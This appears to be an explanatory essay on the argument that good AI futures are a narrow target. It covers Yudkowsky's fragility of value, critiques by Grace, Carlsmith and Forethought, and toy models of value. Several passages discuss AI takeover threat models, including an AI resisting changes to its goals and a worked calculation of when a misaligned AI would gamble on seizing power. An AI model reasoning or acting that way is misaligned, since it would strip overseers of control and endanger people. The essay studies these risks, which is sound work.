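# Are most unforeseen AI outcomes bad? The argument that good futures are a narrow target

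## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

According to the narrow-target argument, an outcome of advanced artificial intelligence that nobody foresaw will probably be bad, because good futures make up a tiny part of everything that could happen. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that he co-founded. The argument matters in practice because every forecast of a new technology leaves something out. Two people can agree about each scenario they have written down and still disagree widely about the danger, because they expect different things from the scenarios they have missed.

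MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the case that AI could cause human extinction, contains a compact version of the argument. Nobody today can predict the specifics of what a superintelligence (an AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity) would do. MIRI does not find this reassuring, since most goals such a system could have would be very bad for people, and most states of the world it could try to produce would leave no room for human life. MIRI considers it a fallacy to infer even odds of a good result from ignorance of the specifics. Critics describe the argument similarly. *The bullseye framework*, an essay by a sceptic, presents it as the claim that among possible AIs, those that want to kill us far outnumber those that don't, so a hostile AI is the default.

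### The premises

These statements range over different collections: possible goals, possible machines, possible states of the world. The widest of them is outcome space, the set of all ways the future could go under some chosen description. A description can be as fine as the position of every atom or as coarse as "humans alive in 2100, yes or no". An unconsidered outcome is one that appears on no forecaster's list of scenarios. With those two terms the argument runs:

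1. Good futures are a small part of outcome space.
2. Unconsidered outcomes fall all over that space, without favouring the good part.
3. Little pulls them back toward the good part.

So most unconsidered outcomes are bad.

Premise 1 is about size. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the point about AI motives in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025): "Caring about us in the right way is a narrow target." Yudkowsky's earlier *Value is Fragile* (2009) holds that human values have several components and that losing just one, if it is the wrong one, could remove nearly all worth from the future. This claim is called the fragility of value. Calling something a "small part" of the space also presupposes a weighting, a rule that gives each region its size (mathematicians call this a measure).

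A target's narrowness doesn't by itself determine how likely it is to be hit. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, calls it a "naive inference" to move from a narrow target to a small chance of hitting it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Only a tiny fraction of genome sequences code for working wings, yet natural selection produced them more than once. The argument's other two premises therefore have to rule out any similar process that would steer unforeseen outcomes toward the target.

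Premise 2 is that the selection process, meaning whatever actually produces an outcome (training, markets, law, deliberate design), is not biased toward the good region in the cases that forecasters overlooked. Some of its support comes from the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when one knows nothing that favours any of them. Some comes from Yudkowsky's remark about first rockets, that an engineer's mistake seldom makes the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel.

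Premise 3 rules out later correction. A future that begins badly might otherwise recover if somebody noticed the error and changed course before its effects became permanent. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay gives a reason to doubt recovery in the extreme case where no mind with power still holds the lost value, because no such mind would want to restore it. MIRI adds a reason that applies to a single machine, arguing that people who try to change an AI's goal are an obstacle to its pursuit of that goal.

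A little algebra keeps the three premises apart. Let *g* be the share of outcome space that is good, *s* the chance that an unconsidered development starts out in the good part, and *c* the chance that something later rescues one that starts outside it. If good starts stay good, the chance of a good result is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*.

Premise 1 makes *g* small, premise 2 makes *s* roughly equal to *g*, and premise 3 makes *c* small. As an invented example, if *g* and *s* are both 1 per cent and *c* is 5 per cent, the chance of a good result is about 6 per cent. If *c* is 70 per cent instead, the chance rises to about 70 per cent, even though the target is just as narrow. If *c* stays at 5 per cent but *s* is 60 per cent, because the process tends to produce good results even where nobody was looking, the chance is 62 per cent. Someone can therefore accept premise 1 in full and still reject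 the conclusion.

### The catch-all, and where the argument enters a forecast

Statisticians and philosophers of science dealt with missing scenarios long before anyone applied the problem to AI. They use a catch-all, the hypothesis "something not on the list", which receives whatever probability the listed hypotheses leave over. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the need for it with a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant. Her two hypotheses are that the kitchen takes the legal precautions, which gives each dish a 1 per cent chance of infection, and that it does not, which raises the chance to 20 per cent. All five dishes test positive, a result expected about once in 3,000 visits to a careless kitchen and about once in ten billion to a careful one. She then thinks of a third possibility, that her test strips were contaminated, which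 the catch-all had included from the start.

The catch-all is awkward because it has no content of its own. Wenmackers and Romeijn write that we can say only that it is none of the explicit hypotheses, so it does not predict any particular evidence. The philosopher Abner Shimony, who discussed the device in 1970, preferred not to give it a number. The statistician G. A. Barnard, in *The “catch-all” factor* (posted in 2015), thought it workable if one could believe in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable. A forecaster of advanced AI may be unable to believe that. Even so, the narrow-target argument is an attempt to describe the catch-all's contents as mostly bad.

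Suppose a forecaster gives the listed scenarios 70 per cent of the probability and judges a fifth of that to be bad. The list then contributes 14 percentage points of risk. The remaining 30 per cent sits in the catch-all, and the total is

0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × *b*,

where *b* is the bad share of the catch-all. If *b* is 20 per cent, the same as for the list, total risk is 20 per cent. At 50 per cent it is 29, and at 90 per cent it is 41. The forecaster has changed no opinion about any scenario on the list, and the total has doubled. The dispute over the narrow-target argument is a dispute about *b*. Somebody who follows Shimony's caution and declines to put a figure on *b* can say only that the risk lies between 14 and 44 per cent.

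The more the list leaves out, the more *b* matters. With 90 per cent of the probability on the list and 10 per cent in the catch-all, the same three values of *b* give totals of 20, 23 and 27 per cent. A list of broad entries leaves out less than a list of specific plots, because an entry such as "AI systems take power from people" covers many detailed stories.

Progress on known dangers widens the disagreement in relative terms. The philosophy paper *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* discusses inference by elimination, which means rejecting the available theories until one remains. This method fails when there are plausible alternatives nobody has thought of. Eliminating hazards from a list has the same weakness. Suppose new evidence rules out every bad scenario on the forecaster's list and bears on nothing else. The 14 per cent assigned to those scenarios drops to zero,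 and the other 86 per cent is scaled up to 100, which raises the catch-all from 30 per cent to about 35. All the remaining risk is now in the catch-all. That risk is 7 per cent if *b* is 20 per cent and 31 per cent if *b* is 90 per cent, so the two forecasters' estimates, which first differed by a factor of two, now differ by a factor of more than four.

### Three meanings of "bad"

People who use the argument mean three different things by a bad outcome. The first is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, which is what MIRI means when it writes about states of the world that leave no room for human life. The second is a future worse than today's world, which is perhaps what most people would understand by a technology turning out badly. The third is a future far worse than the best achievable one.

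This last meaning needs a scale, and Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give one in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. Their benchmark is the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90 per cent of the benchmark's value, and a mostly-great future has at least half. They compare futures using gambles. For example, a eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a coin flip between eutopia and near-term extinction would be better than getting the other future for certain. Extinction has a value of zero, and a future that is pleasant for everyone in it can still score very low.

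The meanings come apart in particular cases:

| Future | Extinction or permanent loss of human control | Worse than today | Far below the best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems run everything and keep a small, contented human population | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| A permanent world dictatorship, run by people | No | Yes | Yes |
| A free, rich and peaceful society that never leaves the solar system | No | No | Yes, on views that give great weight to scale |

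The contented population in the second row is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares call a "terrarium". They regard it as a tragedy on a cosmic scale because people could have filled the stars instead. Separately, they think AIs are unlikely to keep happy humans at all. The society in the fourth row resembles the "common-sense utopia" that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, with a hundred billion happy, free people and an end to war. Whether it counts as mostly great depends on one's moral view. According to a *Better Futures* discussion thread with Moorhouse, a low score need not mean misery, since the present world, even with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

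A premise can hold for one meaning of "bad" and fail for another. *No Easy Eutopia* assumes survival and argues that few of the surviving futures are mostly great, which is not evidence about how many futures kill everyone. Premise 3 can also hold for one meaning and fail for another. A society might quickly notice and reverse a famine or a war but never correct a moral flaw that its own members do not see as one. "Bad" also has to mean the same thing for the listed scenarios and the catch-all when a forecaster adds them together. A forecaster who counts only extinction among the listed scenarios, but in the catch-all counts futures that merely fall short of the best, is adding two different quantities.

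### Goals, utility functions and how developers train a language model

Much of the debate concerns what an AI would aim at. MIRI calls a system's behaviour goal-oriented if the system persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. This definition doesn't require feelings or human-like desires. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which immediately changes its plans when an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win.

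The formal version of a goal is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds the products, and picks the action with the highest sum, called its expected utility. A common example, which Yudkowsky also uses, is a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence. Offered 100 paperclips for certain or an even chance of 300 or none, it takes the gamble, because the gamble's expected utility is 150. People do not appear in the function, so they affect the machine's choices only by affecting the number of paperclips. Writers on AI risk often add the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal.

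Developers train a language model, the kind of AI behind systems such as ChatGPT, rather than writing a utility function into it. The model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which training sets. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes enormous quantities of text, mostly written by people. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training program then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one hundredth. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, a procedure called gradient descent, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

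The resulting model can continue almost any text, from a proof to a threat, and further training narrows its behaviour. In fine-tuning, developers continue the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, something scores them, and the program adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that has learned to predict their ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. *Success without dignity*, an essay about how AI development might go well, distinguishes outcomes-based training, in which the AI takes many unsupervised steps and people judge the end result, from process-based training, in which people supervise and approve each step.

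In all these stages, developers choose the data, the scoring and the learning procedure, and the procedure sets the parameters. MIRI therefore describes modern AIs as "grown" and quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks: "What we did was we designed the learning algorithm." For the same reason, MIRI divides alignment, the problem of reliably directing a superintelligent AI at an intended objective, into two tasks. Outer alignment means picking the right goal, and inner alignment means getting any particular goal into the system at all. If inner alignment fails, a developer can pick the right goal and still end up with a system that pursues something else.

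## Whether losing one part of human value would ruin the future

The narrow-target argument begins with the claim that good futures are a small part of the possible outcomes, and much of the support for that claim comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*. He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. Metamorals are the standards people use to revise their morals, as when they decide that a custom they grew up with is cruel. The thesis covers anything that might steer the future, although Yudkowsky's examples are all single minds with enormous power.

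### Three minds with one thing missing

Yudkowsky imagines three such minds, each with nearly everything people value and each lacking one piece.

- A mind without boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants the feelings people enjoy, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend and has done neither. Yudkowsky likens it to an experience machine, a device from a philosophical thought experiment that feeds its user any life they like.
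- A mind that puts no value on subjective experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is less sure of this case, because he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

He claims only that more than one of the possible omissions would be fatal, not that all of them would be. In all three cases the missing component is entirely absent, and he gives no example of a mind that gives boredom slightly too little weight. Each of the three minds also has sole, permanent control of the whole future.

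The verdicts also depend on moral judgment. Someone who thinks only pleasant experience matters might be content with a universe that replays the best experience forever. Two of the three futures could be full of pleasure, so they are bad mainly in that they fall far short of the best achievable future.

### Why nothing would restore the missing part

In response to the objection that a superintelligence would notice its mistake and fix it, Yudkowsky distinguishes terminal values, which an agent holds for their own sake, from instrumental values, which it holds as means to something else. An agent that considers rewriting its utility function can judge the rewrite only by its current function. A paperclip maximiser that considers caring about friendship would predict that the change leads to fewer paperclips and reject it, even though people would call the result a mistake.

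Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent machine would not necessarily share human boredom. Any intelligent agent has a reason to try new things, but he thinks this reason runs out as the agent learns what it likes. Suppose a machine can choose among 1,000 kinds of experience and tries each one 1,000 times to find out which it likes best. That takes a million trials. If it will have a trillion experiences in all, it spends one millionth of them exploring and the rest on its favorite. Humans keep wanting novelty for its own sake, and Yudkowsky regards boredom as one particular algorithm that evolution happened to give us.

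A commenter on *On the fragility of values*, a post about the same claim, argues the opposite about autonomy. People have hundreds of instrumental values, and leaving one of them off a list of ultimate goals does no harm, because it was never an ultimate goal. This argument works when people want the thing only for what it leads to. If they also want it for its own sake, a machine will supply only as much of it as the machine's own projects require.

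### Why he expects dullness

Many readers resist the essay because they can imagine a galaxy of agents nothing like us who find great value in their own projects, and they don't want to bind it to the prejudices of one species. Yudkowsky says he would welcome that galaxy, including the lives he could never understand, but he thinks it is what the future looks like if things go *right*. Readers assume without noticing that its inhabitants are conscious, learn, choose freely and don't repeat themselves. A machine that doesn't value these traits has no reason to produce them. He and Soares still share the sympathy behind the objection. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* they count themselves among the people who would feel betrayed if humanity built thinking machines only to enslave them.

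In the discussion that followed the essay, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that an evolved alien species would have a high chance of possessing something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of human-style boredom and a low chance of a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximiser that began as self-improving code, or that careless people had programmed, he lowered pleasure and pain to medium and boredom to low. He also compared his opponents to someone with a random lottery ticket who keeps finding new reasons to expect a win. He described the problem as "big space, small target, poor aim", which summarises the narrow-target argument.

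Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for the same blog, replied that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this conclusion. Nobody had steered evolution toward human values, yet it had produced a world with value in it. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values at all, or whether good values became rare only at the stage after ours. Yudkowsky answered that no luck was involved, because we judge the path evolution took by the values it gave us and so naturally approve of where it led.

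This deals with the past, but I doubt it settles the other half of Hanson's question.

 

Yudkowsky's own odds vary with the process that makes the mind. He gives evolution a medium chance of producing boredom and runaway code a low one. So even by his estimates, how much value appears depends on the selection process as well as the size of the target. Hanson later broadened his complaint to say that people who worry about AI are wrong to expect future AIs to be more violent than future humans and to have emptier values.

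### The AI's favourite things

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion in "Its Favorite Things", chapter 5 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 2009 essay starts from human values and removes one, whereas the book starts from an AI with a tangle of odd preferences that happened to earn high scores in training. They argue that if this AI could make anything at all, a world of happy, free people would almost never be its favourite. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* gives two central reasons for doubting that such an AI would keep people anyway: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little.

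Suppose an AI likes receiving grateful messages. People can write them, but they write slowly and need food, land and sleep. A program could write far more of them for the same energy. The AI would keep people only if it cared that the gratitude was real, and Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to lack that kind of detail.

An AI wouldn't have to hate people to kill them. Soares told the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. The book adds that an AI with many preferences is likely to have at least one that is open-ended, so it can always get slightly more of what it wants from slightly more matter and energy.

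Another commenter on *On the fragility of values* objects that things nobody is trying to maximise still appear in large quantities. The modern world, for example, produces a lot of carbon dioxide without aiming to. Human welfare might likewise be a by-product of whatever an AI pursued. But carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel, and the world would produce much less of it if something cheaper replaced the fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to be replaced in the same way.

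The argument also assumes that the AI can get the world it most wants, although almost no human gets theirs. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then about to join the AI developer Anthropic, makes this a separate premise when he reconstructs the book's case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). In his reconstruction, current methods produce AIs with strange drives, those AIs most want a world nearly valueless to humans, and superintelligent ones will be able to take over and get it. The fragility of value supports only the second step.

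### How large an error does how much harm

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that a description of what is good would lose everything if it were even slightly wrong. In her view, the standard examples show what happens when one writer lists human values from memory and forgets an item, much as someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. A hundred people working on the list for a hundred years might come quite close. She expects that a machine that learned from examples of human flourishing would come much closer than a person writing a description by hand.

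In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) develops the comparison with human faces, which could be called fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet image generators that learn from photographs don't leave off noses. She shows eight faces from a face-generating website, without cherry-picking, and says that almost none of the site's faces are blatantly misshapen, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. Yudkowsky's cases show that value doesn't survive when a component goes to zero, but a system that has learned from a lot of data will more probably get many components slightly wrong. She cannot think of a slight difference that would be a catastrophe, and doubts that a slightly different concept of justice or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy would be one.

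Grace adds that human values occupy a region rather than a single point, since people would probably disagree somewhat even after long reflection. An AI with values in that region would be no worse to live under than another person with the same power. This comparison reassures only those who would trust another person with the whole future. Carlsmith has argued that the theoretical case for fragility also applies between humans. Grace concedes that a future chosen by somebody else might be a huge loss by one's own values, but says the problem would then be more general than AI.

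Soares answered the face comparison with "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". A generator produces typical faces, whereas a powerful agent with a learned idea of the good would look for the outcome that scores highest on it. Some evidence supports him. When researchers adjust an image step by step to make parts of an image-recognition network respond as strongly as possible, the basic version of the method produces pictures no person would recognise, full of noise and meaningless fine patterns.

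Grace's defenders replied that nobody has to use a network that way. Image generators draw samples that resemble their training data, and more computing power improves the samples without pushing them toward a grotesque extreme. An AI that planned by similar methods might behave similarly. Soares's side answered that sampling from human examples cannot take a system beyond human performance. Somebody who wants a very good essay doesn't want the most typical one, they argued, and systems that push past the examples run into the same extremes. Both sides can cite planning programs built on diffusion models, the technique behind many recent image generators. Users can make these programs favor high-scoring plans more strongly, which raises the plans' scores but makes them less realistic.

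Ege Erdil, who is less worried about AI than Grace is, still thought her comparison with face generators was weak. A face generator that fails once in a million images does little harm, and its developers can fix the problem, but a system whose decisions can do unlimited damage could cause a disaster even if it failed just as rarely. In the same conversation, Ronny Fernandez, who liked Grace's essay, noted that people can judge a face almost perfectly at a glance but often cannot tell whether a complicated action has served their values.

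### Two meanings of "slightly wrong"

Some arithmetic shows why both sides have a point. Let *u*(*x*) be the true value of a future *x*, and let *v*(*x*) be the score a machine gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than a small amount ε, for any future the machine could bring about. Call the truly best future *a*, and call the machine's choice, the one with the highest *v*, *b*. Then

*u*(*b*) ≥ *v*(*b*) − ε ≥ *v*(*a*) − ε ≥ *u*(*a*) − 2ε.

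The first and last steps follow from the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the machine ranks *b* above *a*. However hard the machine searches, the loss is at most 2ε. So value isn't fragile if "slightly wrong" means a small error everywhere.

Yudkowsky's minds are slightly wrong in another sense, because each differs from human values by one item on a list. They still make enormous errors in valuing some futures. The mind without boredom rates endless repetition highest, though Yudkowsky considers it nearly worthless. *On the fragility of values* draws much the same distinction, concluding that values are fairly robust once fully specified as a utility function but fragile while people are still trying to define them.

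A small average error gives no protection either. Imagine a million possible futures whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A machine scores every one of them correctly except one, which is worth 0 and to which it gives 110. Averaged over all the futures, its error is about a ten-thousandth of a point. What happens next depends on how the machine chooses:

| How the machine chooses | Chance of the misjudged future | Average true value of the choice |
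|---|---|---|
| At random from all the futures | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 50 |
| At random from the top-scoring 1 per cent | 1 in 10,000 | About 99.5 |
| Always the highest score | Certain | 0 |

Grace's faces are evidence that learned scores can be very accurate on ordinary cases, but Soares is worried about the bottom row, where the system picks the highest-scoring option. Even good samples from a face generator are little evidence about the highest-scoring image, because almost nobody ever sees it. The toy example makes the middle row look better than it might on harder problems. Its values are spread so evenly that a random choice from the top 1 per cent is nearly as good as the best. A hard scientific problem may have one workable solution among billions of candidates, and a system that doesn't search that far won't find it.

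### How hard, and by whom

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the dispute over Grace's essay, thought the participants were talking past each other. He describes fragility as a measure of how much worse the result is for people if the motives of the important actors change a little, given a starting state and some account of how events unfold from it. The answer depends on the change chosen and on everything else held fixed. Someone who imagines a single utility maximiser quickly taking control will call value fragile, while someone who imagines many limited systems, kept roughly in line by incentives, will say it isn't, even though the two may agree completely about how far the AI's values are from ours.

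Turner's example of a gentler design is a quantilizer, a system that chooses at random among its better options instead of always taking the best, as in the middle row of the table. The surrounding society also matters. If the algorithms that recommend posts and videos had been introduced to a society that already managed such systems well, he suggests, people might have given them less attention, and flaws in the algorithms' goals would have mattered less.

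John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, would rather leave the course of events out of the definition. He argues that "slightly" presupposes a way of measuring distance. Two ideas of the good that seem close together to a person may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and vice versa. Nobody knows how to write down the human measure, so nobody can check whether a machine has learned it. Rohin Shah replied that machine learning seems good at picking up such measures from data, and that a system would presumably keep learning as it grew more capable. He added that Wentworth's values presumably differ from his own, yet making Wentworth more capable wouldn't obviously lead to doom.

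Grace's 2022 essay gives reasons to doubt that developers will build anything close to a pure maximiser. Strictly maximising expected utility takes more computation than any physical machine could perform, so all real agents, including people, fall short of it. A household robot could run on a huge collection of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", and reliably tidy a house without ever looking for a cleverer way to do it. If stronger maximisers keep producing nasty surprises, buyers have a reason to prefer something closer to that robot. But they also want systems that find solutions nobody has thought of, and Grace doesn't claim to know where the balance lies. In 2019 she also asked whether people could correct a flawed AI faster than its influence grew, which matters only if the AI doesn't take over suddenly.

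### What an AI would do with the world, and whether it would take it

Carlsmith separates what a superintelligence would do after taking over from why it would try to take over. Yudkowsky's essay bears directly on the first question, and may explain why people would regret a takeover, but it has surprisingly little to do with the second, at least when takeover is easy. An AI that would get 99 per cent of what it wants from a world run by people may as well take control for the last 1 per cent if it can do so at no risk and without breaking any of its rules. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose long-term goals are exactly right, so the fragility of value doesn't explain why an AI would seize power.

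When takeover is difficult, fragility matters because it affects how much risk an AI would accept in attempting one. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the AI values a world run by people at 99, an attempt makes sense only when its chance of success is above 99 per cent. If it values that world at 5, any chance above 5 per cent is enough. If a future optimised by an AI is nearly worthless to people, a future optimised by people may also be nearly worthless to the AI, so even an AI with slightly different values could have a strong motive to gamble. This calculation leaves out what Carlsmith calls inhibition, the AI's aversion to what a takeover would involve, such as lying or killing.

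He puts much of his hope in inhibition. He accepts that an AI that pursues long-term goals extremely hard will create a world roughly valueless to people if those goals aren't exactly right, but he denies that anybody needs to build such an AI. An AI that follows instructions can check whether each action complies, instead of working out which action leads to the best universe, so its concepts can be a little off. Image classifiers also represent cats somewhat differently from people, and make some mistakes that no person would, yet they are reliable enough for ordinary use. An odd concept of honesty will lead to odd behaviour somewhere, but showing that this behaviour will be seeking power, in a situation the AI actually encounters, takes a further argument.

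Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem easy. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, and a capable system that is forbidden to lie could find a way to gain power without technically lying. If its aversion to lying is too weak, the goal will override it, and if it is too strong, the system becomes useless. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives in machines smarter than people. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether failure is close to certain.

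### The claim that survives

The fragility of value remains only as a conditional claim. If one agent gains lasting control, pursues some long-term outcome very hard, and badly misjudges even a few of the futures within its reach, the result will probably be far below the best achievable and may contain nothing that people value. Grace's example of faces doesn't refute this, because the faces come from systems that don't search for extremes. Having more agents wouldn't necessarily improve the result. Carlsmith points out that if several AIs divided the universe, and one made paperclips while another made staples, people would be no better off than with paperclips alone. He suspects that agents who constantly have to deal with one another would produce something healthier, but he has found no strong argument that they would.

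The condition fails in many other futures. People might keep control of their machines, or share power with them. They might use systems that follow instructions or search only moderately hard. Some of those futures could be terrible, but an argument about a flawed maximiser is no basis for estimating how many. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 30 per cent of the catch-all consists of futures under one strong optimiser with flawed goals, and that 95 per cent of those are bad. Those bad futures make up 28.5 per cent of the catch-all. If a tenth of the remaining futures are bad, the bad share of the whole catch-all is about 36 per cent, and if nine-tenths are, it is about 92 per cent.

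## How the share of good futures depends on the model of value

The argument about a flawed optimiser doesn't cover futures in which no such machine takes control. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which Moorhouse and MacAskill published in August 2025, is about those futures, and its argument doesn't depend on hostile AI. Even if humanity survives, technology makes everyone rich, and most people get most of what they want for themselves, they expect the result to fall far short of what was possible.

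### A scale built from gambles

On their scale, extinction is worth 0, the best feasible future is worth 1 and a mostly-great future is worth more than 0.5. Any other future is worth *p* if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For example, a future worth 0.3 is as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance that humanity dies out.

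This measure works only for moral views that can compare every pair of gambles and satisfy the other standard axioms of expected utility. It also measures only how good a prospect is, so someone could think the gamble better than the certain future and still think it wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

The size of the target depends on how futures are weighted as well as on how good a future must be to count. Moorhouse and MacAskill weight each future by how likely it would be if humanity survived and people tried no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best, rather than giving every arrangement of matter equal weight. They call a moral view "fussy" if mostly-great futures get less than about 1 per cent of that probability, and "easygoing" if the share is large. They accept that society might still hit a narrow target by aiming at it.

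### A pleasant future with a serious flaw

Their test case is the common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live happy, free lives, science advances safely, nature recovers and animals hardly suffer. Most people would call this a triumph. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the authors' own summary of the paper, compares it with a gamble that offers a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia, which would make it worth more than 0.1 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best possible future is 1, but they argue that those intuitions are mistaken.

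One reason is that the utopia may be tiny. If twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good, a galaxy full of them could be worth billions of times more than a solar system full of them. The inhabitants would have no reason to complain, because a larger society wouldn't make any of them better off.

Another possible flaw is the treatment of digital minds, which might come to vastly outnumber biological people. If the law treats them as property, their lives could be far worse than they might have been, even if they rarely suffer. But if it gives them full rights, they could copy themselves quickly, become a majority of voters and end up running society. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance might then regard the future as almost worthless.

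A society could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Today the main theories of wellbeing mostly agree in practice, because health, education and money make people better off according to nearly all of them. The theories recommend different things once engineers can design minds. A civilisation might fill itself with machines in constant bliss that have no friendships, knowledge or independence. If only experience matters, this could be close to ideal, and a world of striving and achievement would waste most of its resources. But the civilisation would be wasting its own resources on these machines if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves.

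Moorhouse and MacAskill add that flaws this large have been normal. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishment, and even the victims often didn't see these as wrong. Today farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery. Religious conservatives, environmentalists and socialists all think the modern world has gone badly wrong, though for different reasons.

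The history is good evidence that people overlook serious moral errors, but weaker evidence that one error usually removes most of the value. Some of the examples also depend on switching between moral views. For example, the blissful machines are a disaster on one theory of wellbeing and a success on another. The target is narrow on a given view only if several mistakes that are easy to make would each lose much of the value on that same view.

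### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how one flaw can undo much of what is good. Suppose the value of the future is the product of *N* factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity:

*V* = *X*₁ × *X*₂ × … × *X*ₙ.

Each factor is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, and the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages, so with *N* factors the average value of the future is 2^−*N*. A future can score well on most factors and still have a value close to zero. In one of the paper's examples, the six scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of 0.021.

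With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034. One at the 99.9th percentile, which serves as the best feasible future in this example, is worth 0.48.

The paper stops there, and the figures that follow are new calculations with the same model. For five factors, the chance that a future is worth more than some threshold *t* is

1 − *t* × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 + *x*⁴/24), where *x* = −ln *t*.

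A mostly-great future has to exceed 0.24, half of 0.48. This makes *x* about 1.43 and the bracket about 4.10, so the chance is 1 − 0.24 × 4.10, or about 1.5 per cent. If the threshold is 0.01 instead, the chance is about 49 per cent. Good futures can therefore be very rare or nearly half of all futures in the same model, depending on where "good" begins. The benchmark also matters. If the best feasible future is set at the 99.99th percentile, as in the paper's official definition, it is worth 0.64 and only 0.6 per cent of futures are mostly great.

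The assumption that the factors are independent matters just as much. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about animals and the settlement of space too. In the extreme case, one shared cause determines all five factors, so they always have the same score and *V* = *X*⁵. About 25 per cent of futures then exceed the old threshold of 0.24. The value of the best feasible future also rises, to 0.995, and about 13 per cent of futures exceed half of that.

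| How the factors combine | Average value | 99.9th percentile | Share of futures worth more than half of that percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.50 | 0.999 | 50% |
| Two independent factors, multiplied | 0.25 | 0.96 | 17% |
| Five independent factors, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Ten independent factors, multiplied | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| Five factors with one shared cause, multiplied | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
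| Five independent factors, averaged | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

The last row adds the factors instead of multiplying them. A low score on one factor then lowers the total by at most a fifth of the scale, and more than two-thirds of futures count as mostly great. So the narrowness of the target comes largely from multiplying the factors.

There are some good reasons to multiply the factors that make a future valuable. On total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the value of a population is its size times its average wellbeing, so a huge population with empty lives is worth almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that severe depression or chronic pain can spoil a life that is otherwise going very well. But beauty, knowledge and variety seem more like additions to a good life than things whose absence cancels its value. A world of happy, free people who are all rather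 alike has lost something, but it seems odd to say it has lost nearly all its value. A realistic model would probably multiply some factors and add others, and nobody knows how many of each it would need.

The model also assumes uniform draws. If wealth and better knowledge reliably raised every factor above 0.8, even the worst five-factor future would be worth 0.33, and nearly every future would be mostly great by the model's standard.

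### Fussy and easygoing moral views

In its more systematic argument, the paper examines how the best achievable value grows with the resources a civilisation controls under each family of moral views.

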